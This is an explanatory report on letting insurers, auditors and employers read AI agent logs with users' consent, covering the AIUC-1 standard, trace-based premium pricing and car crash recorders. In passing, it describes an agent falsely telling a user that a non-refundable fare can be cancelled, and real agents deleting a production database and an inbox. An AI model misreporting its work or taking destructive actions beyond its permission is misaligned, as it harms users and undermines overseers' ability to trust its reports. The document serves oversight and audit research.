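# Letting Outsiders Read AI Agent Logs with the User's Consent

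## What agent logs contain and who controls them

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. The software that runs an agent normally keeps a record of its work, called the agent log. The log contains what the user asked for, what the model wrote, which tools the agent called and what those tools returned. Consent-based third-party access means the user allows an outsider, such as an insurer, auditor, employer or researcher, to read the log.

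Letting outsiders read logs with users' permission is attractive because the outsiders do not have to rely on the developer's account. An agent's developer can study the logs on its own servers and choose what to publish about them. Whether enough outsiders could read enough logs to act as a check on agents in everyday use is an open question. The answer depends first on what a log contains and who has a copy to share.

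### A flight booking, entry by entry

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log broadly, as any record that arises from using an AI system: the model's inputs and outputs, what its tools return, and metadata such as times and error codes. Researchers at the British and American government AI institutes, the evaluator METR and elsewhere wrote the paper.

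In a hypothetical example, Ana asks an assistant to book a morning flight from Lisbon to Berlin on Thursday for under €250 and pay with the card on her account.

| Step | What enters the log | Trace elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ana types her request | The prompt, with the developer's standing instructions and the list of tools the model may use | None |
| The model plans | Written reasoning, if the product keeps it: search, filter by price, check the refund terms | None |
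| The agent searches a booking site | A tool call with its arguments: Lisbon, Berlin, Thursday, at most €250 | The site's record of the search |
| The site answers | A tool result: €189 non-refundable, €240 refundable | The site's record of the offer |
| The agent asks for approval | Model output proposing the €189 fare, then Ana's "yes" as a new prompt | None |
| The agent pays | A tool call with her name, the fare and a reference to the card, then a tool result with the booking code | A booking at the airline, a charge at the bank |
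| The agent reports back | Model output: "Booked. You can cancel free of charge." | None |

Each entry also records the time, the model and its version, and an identifier for the session, which is one continuous run of an agent for a user.

The agent's last message is false, because Ana bought the non-refundable fare. A reader can catch the error only by comparing the site's answer with the agent's report, both of which are in the log. Without the tool results, nothing would look wrong, so removing text from logs to protect privacy can hide such errors. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) published data on 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The published data leaves out the users' messages and the text of tool inputs and outputs, but includes the character counts. That was reasonable for a study of computing costs,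 but a reader who had Ana's session in that form would learn how long the site's answer was and nothing about refunds.

Her session is also short. An agent log normally covers the entire session, unlike a car's event data recorder, which keeps a few seconds around a crash, and sessions can be very long. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected had a median of 25 tool calls and an average of 101, and one in a hundred had more than 1,400.

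Written reasoning is the least dependable part of the record, because how much of it a user can show an outsider varies with the product. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex save the reasoning to the log file in encrypted form, so users cannot read the whole file. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for a standard session log, describes modern agent software as recording a run in full, chain of thought included, which is only partly accurate for these two products. The Codex transcripts that feed *LEDGER* (2026), an auditing tool for agents, contain summaries of the reasoning only "when present". The sessions in *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset from coding agents that run on the software platform GitHub, do include the reasoning text, but nearly all of them come from a single product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

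Even a full log records only what happens during its own session. If the airline cancels Ana's flight the next day, her log won't show it. If her agent had passed the flight search to a second agent, that agent would have kept its own log. The format in *Agentic process evidence* has a field for the parent session, which would let a reader link the two logs.

### Who holds a copy

Ana's booking can leave records in four places: on the developer's servers, in the systems of the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work, often the user's employer), on Ana's own machine, and with the services the agent called. Which record is fullest depends mainly on where the agent runs.

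The user of a coding agent on a laptop has a great deal of control over its logs. By default, Claude Code saves session transcripts on the user's machine in plain text and keeps them for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Anthropic warns that anything that passes through a tool ends up in the transcript, including file contents and any credentials a command prints, and that file permissions are the only protection. The user can send a transcript to an auditor without asking the developer. The user can also cut the retention period to a day, turn transcripts off, delete them or edit them. An employer that manages the machine can override the user's retention settings.

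The developer receives a copy too, because the model runs on remote servers and uses each prompt and tool result to determine the agent's next step. Anthropic keeps this material for 30 days for both business and individual customers, or for five years if individuals let the company use their data to improve its models. Some enterprise customers have an arrangement under which the company stores nothing after it returns the response. Even then, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the company may keep a session for up to two years if it flags a violation of its usage policy, and its Fable models require retention by default. The developer may therefore have no log to give an outsider, or only logs of sessions it flagged.

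With a hosted assistant, the provider holds the log instead of the user. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT Work browses on a separate computer in the cloud and continues after the user has shut the laptop. The assistant asks for confirmation before it books or pays. Users type passwords into a form that sends them straight to the remote browser without exposing them to the model. For someone like Ana, this is convenient and safer than pasting a password into a chat. But the record of pages and clicks is created on OpenAI's machines, and she has only the part that the product shows her.

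Ana's employer may have less of the record. OpenAI's earlier product, since retired, worked from screenshots of a virtual browser. It offered business customers a feed of conversation records for compliance, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that this feed left out the use of the virtual computer, requests to apps and the chain of thought. An employer relying on the feed could have read Ana's request and the false message about the refund, but not the page that contradicted the message.

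In a hosted system, the company may still hold a chat after the user deletes it. According to *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, OpenAI permanently deletes a Codex chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless OpenAI must keep the chat for security, safety or legal reasons, or has already de-identified it for use in improving its models. The arrangement can also differ between versions of one product. Claude Code's web version runs in virtual machines managed by Anthropic, and its outbound traffic passes through a proxy that keeps an audit log.

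The services that an agent calls see the least of what it does. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a flight-booking website, which sees only the requests that reach it, while the company that runs the agent can generally see all the agent's outputs. The website's partial record is still valuable because the agent did not write it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), the test of whether a log is complete is to compare it with such a record. If the airline has two bookings in Ana's name and the log has one, the log is incomplete.

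Some users download a model and run the whole agent on their own hardware. *Right to History* (2026) points out that no provider controls the log in this case. The user is provider, deployer and overseer at once. Nobody can stop the user from sharing the log, but an outsider has little reason to trust it unless the software makes later changes detectable or records from the services the agent used support it.

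### Grant, release, review, action

Consent-based access has four steps. First, the user gives a grant, a recorded permission that specifies who may read which logs, for what purpose and until when. The holder of the logs then releases them, the reader reviews them, and someone acts on what the reader found.

A user can consent to sharing a log and send it with a single click. After inviting the user to rate a session, Claude Code sometimes asks whether Anthropic may look at the transcript. If the user selects "Yes", the program uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents and the raw log file. It first removes known patterns of access keys but leaves source code unchanged. Anthropic, which is also the agent's developer, keeps the material for up to six months. Giving an insurer or an auditor the same access depends less on software than on who has an interest in allowing it.

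Ana can stop the process by refusing or withdrawing her consent. Whoever holds the copy of the logs controls their release. For the laptop agent, that is Ana, who may leave out sessions that embarrass her. For the hosted assistant, it is the developer, which can refuse, delay, remove the tool results or let the retention period run out. The outside reader may miss the false message about the refund, or notice it and keep quiet because the knowledge is commercially useful.

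An auditor can report a fault, but the developer has to correct the model, the employer has to stop its staff from using the agent, or the insurer has to change the premium. If none of them acts on the report, Ana has given up some privacy without any benefit.

Other ways of getting the same logs have different weaknesses. A developer that monitors itself needs no outsider's cooperation and can study far more sessions than outsiders do. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions for one report on how people use the tool, while Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real-world sessions. A regulator with the legal power to demand logs does not need the user's consent. A court can order disclosure, but only for one dispute at a time and usually after the harm has occurred. An investigator invited by the developer may see more than any user could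 share, but the developer sets the terms.

### How the idea developed

In 2024, when agents still struggled with simple tasks, Chan and colleagues expected them to improve and wanted governments and the public to have "visibility," meaning information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. They proposed identifiers that mark an agent's actions, real-time monitoring, and activity logs kept by the companies that run agents and the services that agents call. The logs would be more detailed for riskier activities, so an agent trading securities would leave a fuller record than one sorting holiday photographs.

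They also warned that a government or company could use agent logs for surveillance, because if agents do most of what people used to do for themselves, a log of the agent is close to a log of the person. They listed several remedies, including data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives would decide who may use the data. User consent serves here as a protection against the abuse of logs, and using it to obtain logs from a company that would rather keep them is a further step.

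In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) wanted outsiders to have real records of use so they could study the effects of AI systems after release. They knew of no model provider that had made such records widely available, though some crowd-sourcing projects collected conversations donated by users. They also noted that courts might need logs after an injury. They left open which company should provide access when one builds a product on another's model. The company that built the product has a reason to resist even when the user is willing, because releasing the logs might expose how the product works.

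A post on an online forum for AI safety suggested that startups that already monitor agents for unintended behaviour could ask their clients for permission to publish each bad case they find. The author guessed that almost no client would agree to publication in general, since a log may contain private code, but even if one organisation in a hundred agreed to release a particular case, researchers would have some real examples. The post mentioned a user of the coding service Replit whose agent had deleted a production database and who seemed to want the problem made public. Asking after a case is found makes consent better informed, because the organisation knows exactly what it would reveal, but it also lets the party with the most to lose choose which failures outsiders hear about.

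Expert guidance has since addressed the logging part of the idea. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up a scientific consensus on AI safety around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and its companion report on agents lists auditability as one of ten principles. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. The contributors want agent makers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans. They want deployers to protect the logs and make them tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. Where several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep the audit trail coherent.

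None of this is binding, and the encrypted reasoning in Claude Code's and Codex's files falls well short of it, at least for a reader who has only the user's copy. For consent-based access, the most useful request is a more modest one, for an interface where users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Users who have never seen a log can hardly judge what they would reveal by granting access to it. The contributors left open who the authorised parties should be and whether a user may add one.

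## Choosing who reads the logs: employers, auditors and insurers

Ana could let several outsiders read the log of her flight booking. Her employer would want to know whether the agent followed the travel policy. An auditor would check whether the assistant's maker controls payments as promised. An insurer would want to know how often such bookings go wrong and who pays when they do. Any of them might notice the false message about the refund, but none of them earns anything by telling the public about it.

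| Reader | What it wants to know | What it can usually get today | What it can do | Where its interest departs from the public's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | What its agents and staff did | Transcripts on machines it manages, partial exports from hosted products | Stop the agent or narrow its permissions | A written finding can become evidence against it |
| Auditor | Whether the promised controls exist and work | Settings, sample log entries, its own test results | Refuse a certificate | The company under audit chooses the auditor |
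| Insurer | How likely and how large a covered loss is | Questionnaires, test results, logs after a claim | Change the price, demand controls, refuse cover | Harm outside the policy costs it nothing |

### Employers

Employers can act fastest. If a booking agent keeps buying non-refundable fares and calling them refundable, the employer can switch it off the same afternoon, take away its payment tool or require a manager to approve every purchase.

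In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures agents, sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response describes a similar case for banks, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The bank should be able to produce its list of approved tools, transaction limits and records of tool calls. An outside tester then tries to make the agent break the rules, but the bank decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

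A certificate from the agent's vendor can't replace a bank's own records. AIUC points out that assessing a model or its provider doesn't establish whether a particular bank has configured the agent properly. It recommends that records include the content the agent retrieved, each tool call with its parameters and results, the permissions the agent used, and every time a person approved or overrode an action.

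Whether an employer can assemble such records depends on the product. An employer can keep the transcripts on laptops it manages, but a hosted agent's export may leave out much of the agent's work, as the feed for OpenAI's retired agent did. Keeping an export for seven years doesn't help if it never included the tool results. For each product, an employer has to find out whether the export includes tool results and how soon the provider deletes the originals. These checks matter most under a zero-retention contract, where the employer's copy may be the only one.

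Many employers with access to logs are poorly prepared to use them. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) cite a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. They suggest that insurers ask a company who is responsible for AI risk, whether that person can explain the main safeguards, and how often staff override the agent. Insurers could answer the last question much better from logs than from a questionnaire.

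An employer that reads its logs may still have good reason to keep the results to itself. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on it. An airline that reviewed its chatbot's conversations could have caught the error earlier. But if it was then slow to correct the error, having known about it could make it harder for the airline to defend itself.

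Trout and colleagues report that in cyber insurance, companies trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings that could serve as evidence of negligence. An investigation of an agent's failure would also examine the employer's conduct, such as whether it ignored warnings from testing. The employer would therefore probably repair the fault quietly, which would help its own customers but leave other companies using the same agent unaware of the problem.

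Ana's log also shows her employer how she works, and she may not feel free to refuse access to it.

### Auditors and the AIUC-1 standard

An audit can inform people the employer would never tell, because many buyers can rely on the same certificate. The best-developed scheme for agents is AIUC's AIUC-1 standard. The company, founded by Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, launched publicly in July 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). AIUC describes the standard as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is the report that software vendors commonly show corporate customers as evidence of their security controls.

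The 15 July 2026 release contains 51 active requirements, covering everything from customer data to catastrophic misuse. AIUC revises the text quarterly. In the first quarter of 2026, for instance, it merged a requirement to document system changes into another on accountability. Frequent revision suits a technology that changes this quickly, but two vendors with the same certificate may have met different requirements, so a buyer should check the release date.

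Under requirement E015, the vendor must keep logs of the system's processes, its actions and the agent's outputs "where permitted", so that people can investigate incidents, carry out audits and explain what the system did. E015 has separate controls for the record of the agent's execution, log storage and log integrity. Another requirement, on unsafe tool calls, includes tracking every tool call.

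An outside check on agents depends on someone reading those logs, but the auditor seems mostly to confirm that they exist. myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces an earlier release of the standard, lists E015 as mandatory, with a check every 12 months. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or its configuration, or a few sample entries showing times, inputs, outputs and user actions. An auditor can learn from this that logging was switched on and which fields it captured. The maker of Ana's assistant could pass even if its logs contained the false refund message and nobody had read them.

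The rest of the scheme doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't require anyone outside the vendor to read a sample of real customers' sessions. Accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. The tests, which the standard requires at least every three months, check for harmful outputs, invented facts and unauthorised tool calls, among other failures. They show how an agent responds to situations that testers thought to create. Under an optional requirement, the vendor monitors its own system, for example by sampling outputs.

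Adding such a sample would be a modest step. An auditor could draw sessions at random from users who had granted access to their logs, then compare what the tools returned with what the agent told the user. AIUC has argued that evidence about a bank's deployed agent should show whether controls worked in practice, and it lists activity logs as possible evidence. It advises against relying on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect the steps the model took, and prefers records of inputs, tool calls, approvals and consequences. By that standard, Claude Code and Codex transcripts would be useful to an auditor even though the reasoning in them is encrypted.

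In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser identifies weaknesses that reading logs would not fix. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its systems count as agents and which to certify. The vendor also picks its auditor, and auditing firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged confidence in SOC 2.

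Zeltser's main concern is the number of roles AIUC plays. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The founders reply that selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it would bear the losses on badly certified agents.

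The reply is partly convincing, because an insurer has to pay claims, whereas the rating agencies did not have to pay when the bonds they had rated failed. Underwriters Laboratories is also a good precedent. Insurers founded it in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark became a condition of insurance and later part of the law. But the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps and how much it passes to other insurers. It also depends on timing, since certification fees arrive at once and serious claims may take years. The incentive also covers only insured losses, so AIUC would lose some reputation but no money if a certified agent leaked a stranger's medical details and the policy excluded the claim.

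AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance. It warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". A simple safeguard would be to let users grant log access to an auditor that neither the vendor nor the insurer selected.

### Insurers and risks they have not priced

Insurers are good candidates to read the logs because they expect to pay for an agent's errors. This gives them a financial reason to find out how often those errors happen, even if the developer would rather not discuss them.

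Most insurers don't know how much agent risk they carry. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in "silent" coverage. Existing policies for cyber attacks, professional errors and general liability neither mention nor exclude agents, so insurers may have to pay claims for a risk they never priced. Nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five reported mature governance.

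The lead author works for AIUC, which would profit if businesses bought dedicated cover. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry consider the warnings overstated for this reason. The many co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, and one each from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the report states that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim. The 90% figure is best taken as a rough estimate.

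Research by the broker Willis found that in the year to January 2026, professional liability insurers moved away from policies that do not mention AI, either covering it explicitly or excluding it altogether. Some carriers, including CFC, have added wording that expressly covers AI. According to Rosanes, a standard form issued in January 2026 lets American carriers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

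Each new blanket exclusion removes a potential reader of the logs, because an insurer that excludes agents from coverage has little reason to read about them, except to prove that the exclusion applies. An insurer that explicitly covers agents needs to know what they do.

Logs matter most when someone makes a claim. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes how the agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and how difficult it was to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. The article identifies the thin audit trail and the agent's unpredictable behaviour as the central problems in pricing such risks. Trout and colleagues observe that without input and output logs, the insurer's claims adjuster has little evidence beyond the policyholder's own account.

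The insurer may also use the log to avoid paying. Three providers hold over 80% of the business market for model access, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now. To apply the exclusion, an adjuster has to show that the model was at fault rather than the policyholder's setup. That could involve running the same prompts on the bare model, or checking the instructions and documents the policyholder supplied.

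An insurer has an unusual incentive to read the logs, since it saves money by proving that a developer's model was defective. Employers and vendors' auditors seldom have such a direct reason to look. But once the insurer has proof, it can refuse the claim without sharing its analysis. Trout and colleagues also expect few claims to be large enough to justify the analysis.

They would prefer insurers to watch agents throughout the policy, and they expect monitoring to develop in two stages. In the first, auditors examine the policyholder's technical and organisational controls every year, and testers try to break the agent about once a quarter. This takes a lot of labour, but insurers learn which controls reduce losses. In the second stage, cloud companies and model developers supply data about their customers' agents directly. An insurer might see how much a company uses a model, which version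 it runs, whether it has turned off content filters, which tools its agents call, and how often they move money or run code. It could also see whether human approval steps work as intended.

The second stage would make monitoring cheap enough for small businesses, but it would also put the developer back in control of the evidence. The developer can choose which measurements to offer, and an insurer that relies on it for data about thousands of customers will hesitate to accuse it of supplying a faulty model. Much of the proposed data also consists of counts and settings. In Ana's case, the insurer might learn that the agent ran one search and made one payment, but nothing about the refund. Insurers need at least some complete logs from users to provide a check that doesn't depend on the developer.

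Insurers can offer lower premiums to companies that supply agent logs. Trout and colleagues cite premium differences of up to about 40% for nuclear plants with good engineering reports and discounts of up to 25% for strong cyber security. They recommend meaningfully lower premiums for applicants who give evaluators deeper access. Car insurers that monitor driving offer the same bargain.

It is less certain whether insurers' attention makes anyone safer. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses among insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. Insurance may have helped, but companies that buy it may also have been more careful to begin with. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers can reduce harm by improving security. Part of the problem is that insurance can encourage criminals,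 who know that the victim can pay. Accidents caused by agents don't involve criminals, so insurers may do better at reducing them.

The public would benefit most if insurers pooled what they learned. Medical insurers have done this through the Closed Claims Project, which turned malpractice claims in anaesthesiology into new safety measures, and premiums fell. Trout and colleagues want a similar shared database of AI incidents, and they accept that government may have to require disclosure or protect those who share. Users who grant access to their logs could help by requiring the insurer to contribute its findings, without names or private text.

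### Turning a log into a premium

Insurers that have the logs still need a way to set prices from them. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a method called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the sequence of tool calls and messages in a session. They price each session using the trace, the customer and the task together, because deleting a file may be harmless on a test machine but ruinous at a bank.

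The method starts by sorting the agent's actions into classes such as read, write, execute, message, database, financial and delete. It uses fixed rules, so anyone can inspect them. The rules can make mistakes. For example, they may label a programmer's session as financial because the code contains financial words.

The rules then rate each action on five properties. Irreversibility, α, is 0 for reading or searching, 0.8 for sending an external message, 0.9 for a completed financial transaction and 1 for a permanent deletion. The others are how much the action could affect (β), how uncertain it is (γ), when it comes in the session (δ) and how clearly the evidence would tie a loss to the agent (ε). The formula for an action's score is:

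action score = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

The weights w₁ to w₄ vary by type of work, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero. The session's risk score, R, is 60% of the average score for all actions plus 40% of the average for the riskiest fifth. Including the second average prevents a long series of harmless searches from hiding one dangerous deletion.

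A second formula, p = σ(aR + b), turns the risk score into a probability of loss. The numbers a and b need adjusting for each type of work. With the default values of 6 and −3, a session with no risky actions has about a 5% probability of loss, and one with a risk score of 0.5 has a 50% probability.

The last step gives the expected claim:

L = p × v × (1 − r) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

- L is the amount the insurer expects to pay for the session, on average.
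- p is the probability of a loss that could lead to a claim.
- v, between 0 and 1, is a discount for how well the evidence ties the loss to the agent.
- r is the share of the loss above the deductible, up to the limit, that the user retains.
- S is the size of the loss if one occurs.
- D is the deductible, which the user pays first.
- C is the limit on the loss the policy counts after the deductible.
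- E means the average over the possible sizes of S.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a $60,000 loss. The policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $40,000 limit, the user retains 10%, and v is 0.8. Subtracting the deductible leaves $50,000, which the limit reduces to $40,000. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $40,000, or $576. The insurer would charge more to cover its costs and the risk of unusually large losses.

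A user might want good logs because the expected claim depends on v. If the evidence were half as convincing, v would be 0.4 and the expected claim would drop to $288. The accident would be just as likely and just as expensive, but the user would be less likely to collect. An insurer that has already taken the premium may therefore have little reason to want a better log.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that repairs some code and then changes a company's live database without a trial run. Six of its ten actions only read files. The database change scores 0.621 and largely determines the result, a 22% probability of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. After allowing for bad outcomes, they arrive at a premium of $12,324 for the one task, which is probably much more than a trial run on a copy of the database would cost.

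The example's result also depends on how it defines the dangerous tail of the session. It counts only the single riskiest action, which gives 22%. Averaging the riskiest fifth, as the paper's general loss model does, gives about 13%. The example assumes that the system would intervene at 15%, so it would stop the database change under the first calculation but not the second.

#### How well the method works

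In a simulated portfolio, a single price for every customer of a product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per session, compared with $569 for prices based on traces. The flat price also overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per session and subsidised some financial customers by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers in the simulation then left, which made the remaining pool riskier and raised the flat price again.

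However, the simulation favoured the method. It gave each session a hidden probability of failure and then generated the agent's actions from that probability, with some noise, so the traces were bound to contain most or all of the information needed to estimate it. The method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.948 with the hidden probabilities, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

Real traces were much less informative. On 5,000 sessions from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs, the risk score had an AUC of 0.637. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls did better, at 0.676, but its scores are harder to explain to a customer disputing a premium. The paper prefers the simpler score for that reason, which is fair, but either score would often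 rank a successful session as riskier than a failed one.

A second expert checked labels for 300 real coding sessions and accepted 295 without change. This is limited reassurance, because the labels were already filled in, which makes agreement easier, and only 53.7% of the explanations for the losses earned a full "yes", while the rest earned a "partial". The dollar amounts came from the paper's own rules, with public incidents as a guide to scale, because insurers don't yet have a history of claims against agents. Xu and colleagues present the results as a way to compare policies and warn against using them as final insurance rates.

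The most promising result is about preventing accidents. An accurate premium changes who pays for an accident without making it less likely, whereas a system that reads the log as the agent works can pause the agent before it does something irreversible. On 1,000 real coding sessions, the paper's method sent 18.8% for review and reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database change and financial action intervened in 25.7% of sessions, and the same average was about $5,000. These dollar amounts also come from the paper's rules, so the comparison between the two approaches is more reliable than either figure. The results still suggest an insurer would gain more from live access than from a bundle of logs at renewal.

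The method has two limitations in Ana's case. Xu and colleagues restrict it to agents with a defined role, meaning fixed tasks, limited permissions and a history of comparable sessions, which excludes a general assistant that both books flights and edits contracts. Even for a dedicated booking agent, the score could be misleading. The payment would rate as highly irreversible, but the score depends on the type of action and not on whether the agent's report is true, so Ana's session would score the same if the agent had described the refund terms correctly.

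### Trading log access for cover

So far the insurer has had no guarantee of getting the logs it asks for. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Insured Agents*, propose a market in which an agent needs insurance to take on important work and must open its logs to be insured. They support the design with a mathematical argument but report no trial.

An insurer, which may itself be an AI agent, puts up money on behalf of the agent that does the work. In return it receives a premium and permission to read the agent's private logs, possibly inside a secure enclave that limits leaks. A user who suffers a loss can file a claim. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can post a bond and appeal to a verifier, and the insurer must match the bond. The loser forfeits their bond and pays the verifier's fee.

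Several insurers could divide the reading. One might examine the agent's prompts and conversations for safety problems while another watches its payments. A third insurer could rely on their certificates and provide the main guarantee without reading everything itself. This would limit how much any one company learns about the user, but both readers could miss a failure that shows up only when someone compares a conversation with a payment, as in Ana's booking.

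Misbehaviour doesn't pay in this model if

S_A + V > G

where G is what the agent gains by misbehaving once, S_A is the deposit it would lose and V is the value of the future business it would lose. Suppose an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating, has a $400 deposit and expects $800 from future work. Cheating costs it $1,200, so it stays honest. The argument also requires that the insurer can afford to pay and that a user with a valid claim finds an appeal worthwhile.

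Everything rests on the assumption that the verifier decides "without error". Hu and Chen state this openly, but it is a great deal to assume about disputes that turn on long logs and ambiguous instructions. To see what happens without it, let d be the chance that a cheating agent suffers the penalty and f the chance that an honest one does. The condition becomes:

(d − f) × (S_A + V) > G

If the system catches 80% of cheats and wrongly punishes 5% of honest agents, the $1,200 penalty deters only as much as a guaranteed penalty of $900. The agent then gains by cheating, unless the deposit and future business together exceed about $1,333.

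Mistakes also invite false claims. If a policy pays $10,000 and requires a $200 bond and a $100 fee, a user with no real loss risks $300 for a chance at $10,200. False claims become profitable, on average, once the verifier wrongly upholds about 3% of them. Higher bonds would discourage these claims, but also honest claims from people with little money.

Better logs would reduce both kinds of error, which is a good argument for the proposed exchange. But the verifier only gets involved after a user notices a loss and complains, and Ana won't discover the truth about her fare unless she tries to cancel. If only half the victims of some form of cheating notice it, d cannot exceed 0.5 even with a perfect verifier, and the penalty has to be twice as large as it would if they all noticed. The insurer can read the logs and might notice first, but telling Ana would expose it to a claim.

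Hu and Chen list other open problems. An insured agent may take more risks, insurers may collude with the agents they cover, and many agents built on the same AI model may fail together. Bystanders are also a problem, because only the user can claim under this insurance model. If Ana's agent sends a colleague's passport number to the wrong website, the colleague has no policy to claim on and may never find out. The insurer could see the leak in the log and do nothing, because it has no claim to pay.

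## Specifying what the log must record

An insurer or auditor with permission to read an agent's logs can see only what someone chose to record. No binding rule specifies what an agent's logs must contain. Cars offer a working example, because American regulators have had such a rule for crash recorders since 2006.

### The crash recorder in American cars

A federal regulation, Part 563, sets out what a car's event data recorder must store. Carmakers don't have to fit a recorder, but any they do fit must comply. According to *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, an estimated 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had a compliant recorder.

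Each recorder must store 15 items:

| Required items | Period covered |
|---|---|
| Speed, accelerator position, brake on or off | 20 seconds before the crash, ten times a second (previously five seconds, twice a second) |
| Change in forward speed | Up to a quarter of a second from the start of the crash, 100 times a second |
| Largest change in forward speed, and when it occurred | Up to 0.3 seconds from the start |
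| Driver's seat belt, airbag warning lamp | One second before the crash |
| Time each of the two front airbags took to deploy | During the crash |
| Count of ignition cycles at the crash and at download | One reading each |
| Number of impacts, and the time between them | During the crash |
| Whether the recorder saved the complete file | After everything else |

The recorder constantly refreshes a temporary memory and saves the contents only when the vehicle's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset fires. If an airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the data so that nothing can overwrite it. If a lesser impact occurs when the memory is full, the carmaker may have the recorder either replace an older event or leave the new one unrecorded.

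The regulation, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, also sets how accurate the readings must be. Speed has to be right to within 1 km/h, changes in speed to within 10% and airbag timing to within two milliseconds. Most of the data must survive the standard crash tests and remain readable for at least ten days. Within 90 days of a model's first sale, the carmaker must make sure a tool for reading the data is on the market, so investigators can buy one instead of asking the carmaker for help.

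The length of the recording has changed because five seconds was too short. NHTSA originally proposed eight seconds but reduced it to five after public comments. Congress later ordered a study, and researchers at Virginia Tech found that recorders had missed the moment the driver began to steer in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes where the car left the road. They then used recordings of everyday driving to measure how long drivers' actions before a crash last. Twenty seconds covered 90% of them. Without intersections, 12.3 seconds would have been enough. Moving to 20 seconds at ten readings a second increases the data on speed, accelerator and brake from about 30 readings to about 600.

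Carmakers were supposed to comply from September 2027. They objected that the recorder would need more memory and larger capacitors, which keep it powered long enough to save the data if the car's electrical system fails. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a final rule from May, gave them more time. A quarter of each manufacturer's vehicles must comply in the year from 1 September 2028, half in the next year and three-quarters in the year after that. All must comply from 1 September 2031, with one extra year for small manufacturers and two for vehicles that are altered or built in stages.

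Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay, arguing that the change needed only minor software updates and a little extra memory, and that full compliance would now come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set. The carmakers' trade association had warned that the 2027 date might lead some companies to disable their recorders, which would be legal because Part 563 applies only to cars that have a recorder. If a rule for agents likewise applied only to products that keep a log, developers could easily avoid it by offering a product that keeps none.

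### The international version

*UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), closes that loophole for the vehicles it covers by forbidding any means of switching the recorder off. It still requires only five seconds of data at two readings a second, but it covers many more items, including the state of automatic emergency braking, cruise control and assisted steering. These help an investigator work out whether the driver or the car was in control. The recorder must have room for at least three events, and it is also triggered by sideways impacts and the release of a pedestrian protection system.

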